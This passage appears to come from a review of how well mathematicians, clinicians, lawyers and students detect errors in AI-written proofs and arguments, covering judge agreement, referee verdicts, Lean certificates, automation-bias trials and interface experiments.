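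Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. They solve 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², where p is the error rate, because two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The formula assumes that judges make mistakes independently and are equally likely to misjudge every proof.

The team reports that most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which suggests that judges missed flaws more often than they rejected sound proofs. Suppose that all the disagreements arose this way, so that judges never rejected a sound proof. Disagreements would then occur only among the 57% of proofs that were flawed, and the chance m of missing a flaw would satisfy 0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096. That gives a miss rate of about 9%, or a hit rate of 91%. The true hit rate is probably lower, because when one judge misses a subtle flaw, the other often will too,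 and the data then count the two misses as an agreement.

Partway through, the team also began showing judges a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which was told not to give a verdict. Judges said this made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This check might reveal judges who were deferring to the model, but two judges who saw the same list could still agree with each other more often than two who worked without one.

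### When graders and AI judges disagree

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models judge 1,000 olympiad proofs. The proofs came from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which published them with scores from human experts. Grayzel counted a proof as a pass only if all three models passed it. The result differed from the human verdict on 121 proofs.

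Grayzel gave 40 of the disputed proofs to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, without showing it the verdicts of the human grader or the AI judges. Its verdict matched the human grader's in 22 cases and the AI judges' in 18.

That is close to an even split, but it covers only the disputed proofs, which are 12% of the set, so human graders may do much better than chance overall. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and the 40 cases were typical of the disputed proofs, the human verdict was wrong on about 6% of the 1,000 proofs, plus any on which the human and the AI judges made the same mistake. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 was always right.

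In the disputed cases, GPT-5.5 usually accepted the broad argument and decided on a single technical point, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The scoring scale also contributed to the disputes. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, with a pass mark of 6. Of the 45 proofs that they passed and the human failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The human thought these proofs were substantially right but had a real gap, and the AI judges had no score for that.

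Mathematicians disagreed about whether proofs were valid long before they had AI-written ones to grade. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds even after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

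So these people knew about the objection and did not think it was fatal, whereas most of the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus came from errors that a judge had failed to see. A second reader can help catch an overlooked error, but may only add another opinion when reviewers have different standards. In that case, it would be more useful to tell reviewers in advance what a proof may leave out. The 2013 study used a single argument, though, so it can't show how often standards differ on an ordinary proof.

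### First Proof and verdicts that changed

Graders of research-level proofs often have no published solution or established marking scheme to work from. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on results they have proved but not yet published. The paper that launched the project, *First Proof* (2026), notes that a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a solution may be right even if it looks nothing like the mathematician's own.

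AI companies and members of the public posted solutions to the first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, and mathematicians discussed them online. The organisers did not grade them. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but Scientific American reported soon afterwards that mathematicians had pointed to potential holes in at least one of the six. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that OpenAI changed its number to five or more after expert feedback, and that one solution it had been confident about was incorrect. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, appeared to have solved six problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that experts disagreed about one of them.

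For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. Harvard FAS reported that the organisers considered human referees essential because AI systems can take unconventional approaches and invent results. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An editorial board then settled on one verdict for each solution.

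Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the organisers gave them a test. Revisions were minor, and the solution passed, if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix any error or gap without anyone checking the correction. This rule is practical, but referees have to predict how hard a repair will be, and two who find the same gap can disagree. Scientific American described the threshold as "somewhat murky" and noted that some solutions fell on the edge of it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two more received a solution that needed major revisions.

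All three referees rejected one solution to a probability problem because it relied on a false lemma, to which they constructed an explicit counterexample. For another solution, one referee called it essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions because of the wording. A referee also found a step in a geometry proof unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Rejecting that proof on first reading would have been a false alarm.

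Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions often worked through routine parts in great detail and then skipped over the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". In 12 of the 39 solutions, referees flagged a citation that was wrong, was invented or did not support the claim. A reviewer who samples a few steps at random could easily see only the careful parts, so it is probably better to start with the step the argument most depends on.

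The referees did most of this grading in a two-day meeting, reading up to four solutions of up to 12 pages each. Scientific American noted that journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". Nobody knows how many flaws the referees missed, because their own verdicts are the standard for which solutions count as correct.

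In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had proved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of these proofs, including their own work. They found no confirmed error in any of the main results, although the assessments varied in depth and three of the ten results had only one assessment.

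One of those three involved an objection that the reviewers later withdrew. A lemma on quantum information had a condition about the average probability of failure, written in the manuscript as a W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF lost the bar, so the condition seemed to be about success. The objection made sense for the altered formula, which had a counterexample, but that formula was not in the manuscript. Anyone who tallied the reviewers' findings before checking the typeset page would have counted this false alarm as a real flaw.

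The two reviewers of another of the ten results, an inequality in geometry, found no errors but never agreed on how much revision the proof needed. One asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several passages were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the checking as incomplete and decline to average the two recommendations. For a third result, on the difficulty of certain computational problems, better evidence came from outside the reviews. Another mathematician proved a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's conclusion if the definitions match. That supports the conclusion without anyone having to find every flaw in the original proof.

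In *QED* (2026), a paper on an open-source system for writing research proofs, an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists who reviewed those 17 accepted them all. This is a good result for the verifier if the specialists were right. But it is weak evidence that the specialists can find flaws, because the 17 proofs may not have contained any. The sample is also small, so even if the specialists made no mistakes, up to about 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts could be wrong.

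### What a proof checker changes

Some AI proofs are too long for people to check in practice. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) left geometry out of its tests because models can turn a geometry problem into so much algebra that a human audit becomes impractical. In the tests it did run, a panel of IMO medallists audited 50 model-written proofs and agreed with an AI grader on 48 of them.

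Software can check a proof of that length if someone translates it into a formal language. In Lean, the best-known system for this, a person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results that have already passed. Users can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved, so a finished proof must not contain that word. Once a proof passes, nobody needs to read it to look for false steps.

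Such translations have become much easier to get. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared ordinary and formal proofs on problems from the Putnam, a university competition. Of the models they compared, the best one writing ordinary proofs solved almost 83% of the problems they evaluated, while the best one writing formal proofs solved less than 19% of its set. A year later, OpenAI's internal model formalised all ten of its research results in Lean.

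People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n" is therefore true in Lean, and the kernel will accept a proof of it, but a reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand what had been proved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on AI and formal mathematics, explains that a checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions, and that separate evidence is needed to show that the result matches the intended mathematics.

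The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 is a good example of this division of labour. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones at answering yes-or-no questions about typical inputs. A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof, which has a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed it as a conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

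In its mathematical form, the conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 1 or −1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and varies enough, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. The lower limit on that influence may depend on the degree and the amount of variation, but not on the number of variables. If a formal version let the limit shrink as the number of variables grew, the theorem would follow from a standard inequality and would be far too weak to settle the question. Lean would accept either version, so a person has to read the statement and follow its definitions to tell which one it is.

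Comparing the formal theorem with the published one is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but a mistake in the comparison can make the certificate worthless for its intended purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even when the two theorems match, an announcement may claim more than the published theorem establishes.

A certificate also covers only the formal proof. The geometry result whose reviewers disagreed about revisions has a certificate too, but the reviewer who asked for major revisions was judging whether a mathematician could follow and verify the argument in the manuscript. A Lean proof of the same theorem doesn't fill the gaps in that text. The grading studies don't show how reliably people would notice a subtly wrong formal statement, because their reviewers judged proofs of statements that other people had already checked.

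## Clinicians, lawyers and other specialists checking model arguments

A doctor checking a model's diagnosis has to rely on knowledge that isn't on the page, because a proof checker like Lean can't verify it, and two doctors may have learned different things. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al., 2025) provides the widest evidence on how specialists check model arguments. Its data sets record the errors that experts in medicine, law, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban found in model-written arguments. The arguments came from models of 2023 and 2024, so they show little about how often current models make mistakes. They are more useful for showing where specialists disagree and why it can be hard to tell who is right.

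### Medical questions with a doubtful answer key

In the medical part of the project, clinicians read a model's argument for its answer to an exam question and then gave their own answer. They could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but their answers matched the answer key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time. The team had chosen questions that were hard for the model, so these figures don't measure how clinicians would do on an ordinary exam.

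In 97 of 319 cases, neither of the two clinicians gave the answer in the answer key. The clinicians may have been wrong, perhaps because the model's argument persuaded them, or the key may have been wrong. The key and the clinicians may also both have been right by local standards, because the key followed US practice and the clinicians followed UK practice.

The agreement figures imply that the two clinicians gave the same answer in about 79 of the 97 cases. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched in only about 32. Careless slips are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the 97, but several other explanations remain. The clinicians would tend to agree if the same persuasive argument had misled them both, if they had both spotted the same error in the key, or if they had both learned UK practice. To separate these explanations, the team would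 have needed an independent check of the key and clinicians who had not seen the model's argument, some of them trained in the US.

Choosing questions that are hard for a model also makes errors in the answer key more common. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, its key is wrong on 30 of them, and a model finds the correct answer 90% of the time. The model will disagree with the key on about 27 of the 30 questions with a wrong key, which it answers correctly, and on about 97 of the other 970, which it gets wrong. If researchers keep only the questions on which the model and the key disagree, the key will be wrong on about 27 of 124, or 22%, compared with 3% in the original exam.

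Partway through, the team told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. (The last two figures for the model and the key add up to 115%, so the two must have given the same answer on at least 15% of the later questions. The selection was therefore milder than in the example above.)

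This looks like evidence that the model had been persuading the clinician of wrong answers. If errors in the answer key had been the main problem, there would be no obvious reason for a more suspicious clinician to agree with it more often. But the other reviewing group did not change after the same warning, and because this was a before-and-after comparison, the clinician might also have improved with practice or met easier questions. The warning could also have raised the score without helping the clinician find flaws, since someone who knows that the model is often wrong can switch to their second choice whenever they are unsure. An experiment that randomised what reviewers believed about the model would address practice and question difficulty, but not this switching.

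Recchia and colleagues also report how well outside clinicians told flawed medical answers from sound ones. The clinicians caught only 44% of the flawed answers but wrongly flagged just 8% or so of the sound ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 68%.

If the answer key labelled some sound answers as flawed, that hit rate would look lower than it really was. If a fifth of the answers labelled as flawed were sound, and the clinicians objected to 8% of those, as they did with other sound answers, their hit rate on the real flaws would have been about 53%, and they would still have missed nearly half.

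### Sentences in surgery and Lojban

Specialists in surgery, law and Lojban had the more detailed task of reviewing model-written answers sentence by sentence. Lojban is a constructed language based on formal logic, with a grammar strict enough for a computer to parse. Few people know it well, but those who do can often settle an argument by pointing to a rule.

Two reviewers checked 2,383 sentences about surgery. Both flagged 598, only one flagged 479, and neither flagged 1,306. They agreed on 1,904 sentences, or 80%, but most of that agreement was on sentences neither had flagged. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 56%. With a single reviewer, the list of errors would therefore differ substantially depending on who that reviewer was.

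For Lojban, the same calculation gives 84% raw agreement and 78% overlap. The overlap is much higher than for surgery partly because reviewers flagged many more of the Lojban sentences, and the more sentences two people flag, the more their flags will coincide by chance. The gap therefore overstates any difference in how easy the two subjects are to check. The last two rows of the table adjust for this, assuming that the two reviewers in each subject flagged equally often.

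| | Surgery | Lojban |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Flagged by both, out of those flagged by either | 56% | 78% |
| The same overlap if flags fell at random | 21% | 48% |
| Estimated kappa | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Lojban still comes out ahead, but by much less. For law, kappa was about 0.52, close to the estimate for surgery.

These figures don't show who was right. When only one surgeon flags a sentence, the other may have missed an error, or the first may have been too strict. The sentence may also be a reasonable simplification that one of them would allow in an answer to a patient. In the science and mathematics sets, Recchia and colleagues found that the location of an error could be ambiguous even when both the correct and the flawed answer were known. This is consistent with how mathematicians struggled to agree on the first wrong step, and it suggests that more specialist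 knowledge would remove only some of the disagreement.

### What a test case adds

The programming reviewers disagreed far less. They had to supply test cases (inputs with known correct outputs), and only 32 of about 650 verdicts, or about 5%, were disputed. Judges disagreed over competition proofs in the Open Proof Corpus at roughly twice that rate.

Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts with a "best so far" of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. This works for 4, 9 and 2, but for −3 and −1 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. One reviewer may think the code looks fine, while another may vaguely suspect that negative numbers will cause trouble. Once the second reviewer writes down −3 and −1 as a test, the first can run it and see the wrong output, so they can settle the question without comparing credentials or confidence.

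Reviewers need expertise to think of the right test. A novice might try ten lists of positive numbers and conclude that the program is correct, so requiring reviewers to supply tests doesn't make them interchangeable. The requirement also works better for objections than for approvals, because one failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes a hundred tests can still fail on the next input. Reviewers can also disagree about the specification. If one of them tests the program on an empty list, they first have to agree on whether it was supposed to handle one.

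A test is also much better at showing whether a program works than whether an explanation of it is right. The project got 95% agreement on verdicts, but it found fault with 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict. In the example above, someone might say that the program fails because its loop skips the last number. The test with −3 and −1 confirms that the program fails, but the loop is fine, so changing it wouldn't help. A team that needs the reason for a failure, for example to repair the code or train a model, would have to test that reason separately. Here it could change only the starting value and run the program again.

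Medicine has partial equivalents, such as a biopsy that later confirms or rules out a diagnosis. No such test can check the answer to an exam question about a fictitious patient, which is one reason disputes over the answer key are hard to resolve.

### Lawyers with and without a court's judgment

In law, a court's decision can partly serve as a test of a model's argument. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns Korean court judgments into lists of issues, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The policy covers only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents, so a good argument has to address whether the cause of death was external, such as choking, or an existing illness. OpenAI's o3 model wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked.

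Two groups of licensed lawyers used these lists to check model arguments on 44 cases. For each issue, they recorded whether the model had raised it and whether the model's conclusion matched the court's. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. That is far above the kappa of about 0.52 for law in *FindTheFlaws*, where reviewers had to decide for themselves what was wrong.

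The lists probably explain much of the difference, but the scoring may have contributed too. Lee and colleagues calculate agreement on a ten-point score, and five of the points depend only on whether the model predicted the court's final order. The lawyers had no real decision to make on those points, so agreement on the reasoning alone may have been lower. Because each list comes from the court's judgment, a good argument that the court never considered earns no credit. Lee and colleagues made the lists with language models and corrected them by hand for the 300 test cases.

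Without such a list, legal experts can differ a good deal. For *LEXam* (2025), a test based on law exams, three experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10 after brief instructions. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but the weighted kappa was only 0.49 and the average difference was about two points. Correlation measures whether experts rank the answers similarly, so it can be high even if one of them is consistently harsher. A harsh marker and a lenient one will still disagree about which answers are good enough.

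In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three annotators recorded whether each expected step of the legal reasoning was present in a model's argument. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Kappa's formula implies about 96.5% agreement by chance alone, which happens if annotators mark around 98% of steps as present. The paper attributes the low kappa to this lack of variety, which seems right. But the 97% is not good evidence of careful review, because annotators who marked every step as present without reading would have agreed completely. The study had too few missing steps to show whether people would notice one.

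### Physicians who receive wrong advice

The studies above ask specialists to look for errors. In practice, a doctor is more likely to consult a model while doing another task, and several recent trials have tested what happens when the model's advice is wrong.

The clearest study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, which here means much the same as overreliance. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half the physicians got correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted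 errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with correct advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

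Those averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If both groups scored 90.5% on those cases, the physicians given flawed advice must have scored about 62% on the three altered cases, so they were not simply copying the model. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice did not affect the others, the 29-point drop on the altered cases would be about 41 points among those who consulted ChatGPT.

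It is harder to say how much of this is overreliance. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) planned to treat a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without advice, so the trial can't show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone. If unaided physicians would have got 75% of the altered cases right, for example, about half of the 29-point gap would come from losing good advice and half from following bad advice. The trial does show convincingly that it matters whether the model is right, and that a 20-hour course doesn't remove the problem.

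A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these cues only in combination, so the benchmark figure may have added nothing. Physicians could also have scored higher by ignoring recommendations marked red, without working out what was wrong with them.

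Citations give a doctor something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw an AI system's response with its sources, judged whether each source supported the response, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

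In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned to see a supporting source. Those who already found the system's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the two separately. Trusting a supported answer was also sensible on average, since the system was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But relying on that support failed the physicians in the cases where they most needed a second check.

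Citations seem to work better when the question is whether a document contains something. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court ruled against a defendant who never responded. The researchers found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, and that 32% contained errors that needed correcting first. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the relevant passages. Its users made fewer errors and were 25.9% faster per requirement. The gains were largest in work that involved a lot of searching, with up to 62% fewer errors. A reviewer can open the cited page and see whether the signature or the amount is there, without the judgment a dermatologist needs to decide whether a textbook passage applies to a particular patient.

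There is less evidence on how lawyers respond to flawed *arguments*. The nearest equivalent to the physician trials is a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, published in April 2026. According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 law students used Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only to edit their final draft. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students who began with stronger analyses sometimes produced worse work after adopting the model's revisions. They presumably accepted changes they were capable of rejecting. But the participants were students, not practising lawyers, and the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial has no detection rate to compare with the medical figures.

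### Do the written steps help a radiologist?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4, including its natural errors, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

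Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support that conclusion. Radiologists who saw a list followed the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis only 30% of the time, but that was about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with no reasoning (25% to 31%).

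Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis must have other sources. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps, instead of 15, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the team adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect in a stricter check limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but that check also excludes many of the cases where the format could matter. The step-by-step output was wrong for only four patients, so the 30% figure could easily have been different with four others.

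Earlier studies also give little reason to expect explanations to expose errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

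### How much experience helps

Spitzer and colleagues also looked at specialised radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty. Step-by-step reasoning from the model raised their accuracy by 13 points over the group without help, about the same gain as for radiologists overall. This rise in overall accuracy doesn't show how often the specialists caught the model's mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

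| Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that measured accuracy only while its system was working well could conclude that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones but still misread more than half of the scans. The suggestions were simulated and came without reasoning, so the experiment measures deference to a verdict more than the ability to check an argument. The researchers had also tried hard to make the system look reliable.

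*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few studies have measured automation bias in people near the start of their training.

Doctors can also have trouble when the evidence against a model arrives later, from their own patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told physicians that an AI system had classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as less so, though both groups responded equally well. The physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw each result. These results were enough to show that the classification was wrong, but the physicians struggled to learn this. In the first of the two experiments, the medicine was moderately effective, so it failed for some patients in both groups. No single result could therefore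 contradict the system, and physicians had to track outcomes across many patients to notice that the two groups were the same.

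## Students checking the same reasoning in different layouts

In the radiology trial, the model's output differed in content as well as layout, so the trial couldn't show whether layout alone helps people find flaws. Two experiments with university students come closer to testing that, but they seem to disagree about plain step-by-step text. In one, it was the worst of four layouts. In the other, it had the fewest false alarms of six formats, and students who flagged a step in it were the most likely to flag the one with the error.

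### One problem in four layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates at two US universities. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Every student had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so they could presumably have solved the problems themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote solutions of four to seven steps and inserted flaws into most of them.

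The study's 2026 project page illustrates the layouts with a math problem about finding the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

The plain layout presents the reasoning as text to read from top to bottom. A second layout cuts the text into blocks, which the student steps through with playback buttons. A third turns the steps into lines of simple code and tracks each variable's value. The fourth is a diagram with one chain of boxes for width and another for length. Each chain goes from inches to feet, and the two meet at the area.

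The diagram could make some omissions easier to see. In the project page's short example of the block layout, the last step multiplies 5 feet by 10 feet, but no earlier step works out the 10-foot length. In a diagram, there would be an obvious gap where the steps for the length should be.

The three interactive layouts also place the problem next to the solution, list its key numbers in a summary and give each variable its own colour. The plain layout has none of these aids.

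Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one layout and gave them ten solutions to check. One was sound, and the other nine each contained a different kind of flaw. Students marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, typed in the step they thought was wrong. They had no time limit but could not change an answer after submitting it.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
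|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Blocks | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students using any of the three interactive layouts did significantly better than those using plain text on the first two measures. The three layouts did not differ significantly from one another on verdicts. The effect size for the diagram implies that a randomly chosen student who used it would have more correct verdicts than a randomly chosen plain-text student about three quarters of the time, counting ties as half.

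The experiment can't show which feature helped. The summary of key numbers might account for much of the gain, and it could just as easily go above plain text. Revealing one step at a time is probably not essential, because the code layout didn't do that and its users did at least as well as those who saw blocks.

### Nine flawed solutions out of ten

A student who marked all ten solutions incorrect without reading them would get 90% of the verdicts right, which is higher than the average for any layout. The diagram's 85.6% alone is therefore not enough to judge how well its users separated flawed solutions from sound ones.

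It does set limits on the hit rate. If every student in the diagram group accepted the sound solution, their hit rate on the flawed ones must have been 84%. If they all rejected it, the hit rate was 95%. For plain text, the same calculation gives 71% to 82%. These ranges don't overlap, so the diagram group must have caught a larger share of the flaws. The ranges for blocks (78% to 90%) and code (81% to 92%) both overlap the plain-text range.

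Undergraduates reading plain text missed at least 18% of the planted flaws in grade-school mathematics, even on the most favourable assumption. They spent about a minute on each solution, and some may not have been trying very hard. Zhou and colleagues excluded four of the original 129 students for unusually short or long completion times.

A higher hit rate can also come from greater suspicion. Suppose one group flags 80% of flawed solutions and 20% of sound ones, while a second flags 90% and 50%. If nine in ten solutions are flawed, the first group gets 80% of verdicts right and the second gets 86%. But the second group's balanced accuracy is 70%, compared with 80% for the first. An interactive layout could therefore have produced more correct verdicts just by making students more suspicious.

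Localisation is more informative than verdicts because students can't do well at it just by rejecting every solution. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who rejected them all and guessed the faulty step at random would be right only about one time in five. All four groups did far better, and the gap between plain text and the diagram was larger for localisation (19 points) than for verdicts (12 points).

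The paper's description does not make clear whether the localisation figures are shares of all flawed solutions or only of those that students flagged. If they cover only flagged solutions, students using plain text found the wrong step in 47% to 54% of all flawed solutions, and students using diagrams did so in 72% to 81%. Under either interpretation, the diagram group leads by at least 17 points.

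Neither measure is much use for estimating false alarms, because each student saw only one sound solution, which leaves about 31 verdicts on sound work per layout. If 6 of those 31 were false alarms, the rate would be 19%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 38%. Even if one layout doubled the false-alarm rate, the experiment might well not detect it.

The paper also contains some statistical mistakes. It reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time, and the version prepared for the IUI 2026 conference still repeats it for all three. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical values. The result probably belongs to the verdicts, which come first. Localisation shows larger differences in the pairwise tests, so its correct result would probably be at least as strong.

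The printed result for time is hard to believe. The groups' averages differ by at most seven seconds, the standard deviation within each group is around 40 seconds, and none of the pairwise comparisons is significant. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the interactive layouts save time. One of the localisation tests also has a U statistic of 300.8, which is impossible because U can only be a whole number or end in .5. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the percentages in the table.

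### Which flaws students missed

The nine kinds of flaw are errors in calculation, counting, units, operators, formulas and values taken from the problem, along with contradictory steps, missing steps and invented information. In the bathroom problem, dividing 60 inches by 10 would be a unit error, and adding 5 and 10 to get the area would be an operator error. Some of the other kinds are harder to find by checking arithmetic. If a solution used eight-inch tiles, every calculation could still be correct, so a student would have to compare the solution with the problem to notice the error.

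Zhou and colleagues plot the results for each of the nine kinds of flaw in an appendix, but they don't state in its text which kind students missed most. They report that the differences between layouts were not significant for any kind. Because the interactive layouts still did better for most kinds, they conclude that the benefits apply to different types of error.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Each student saw one example of each kind of flaw, so comparing two layouts on a single kind relies on about 31 verdicts per layout. If the true rates were 73.5% and 85.6%, the gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error, and the test would usually not detect it. The benefit could be similar for all nine kinds of flaw or concentrated in two or three.

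### Six ways to write out an answer

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six kinds of text without interactive tools. They recruited students through class announcements at Oregon State University, and 50 completed the experiment in time. Another 13 dropped out, so the students who remained may have been more careful than the group that started.

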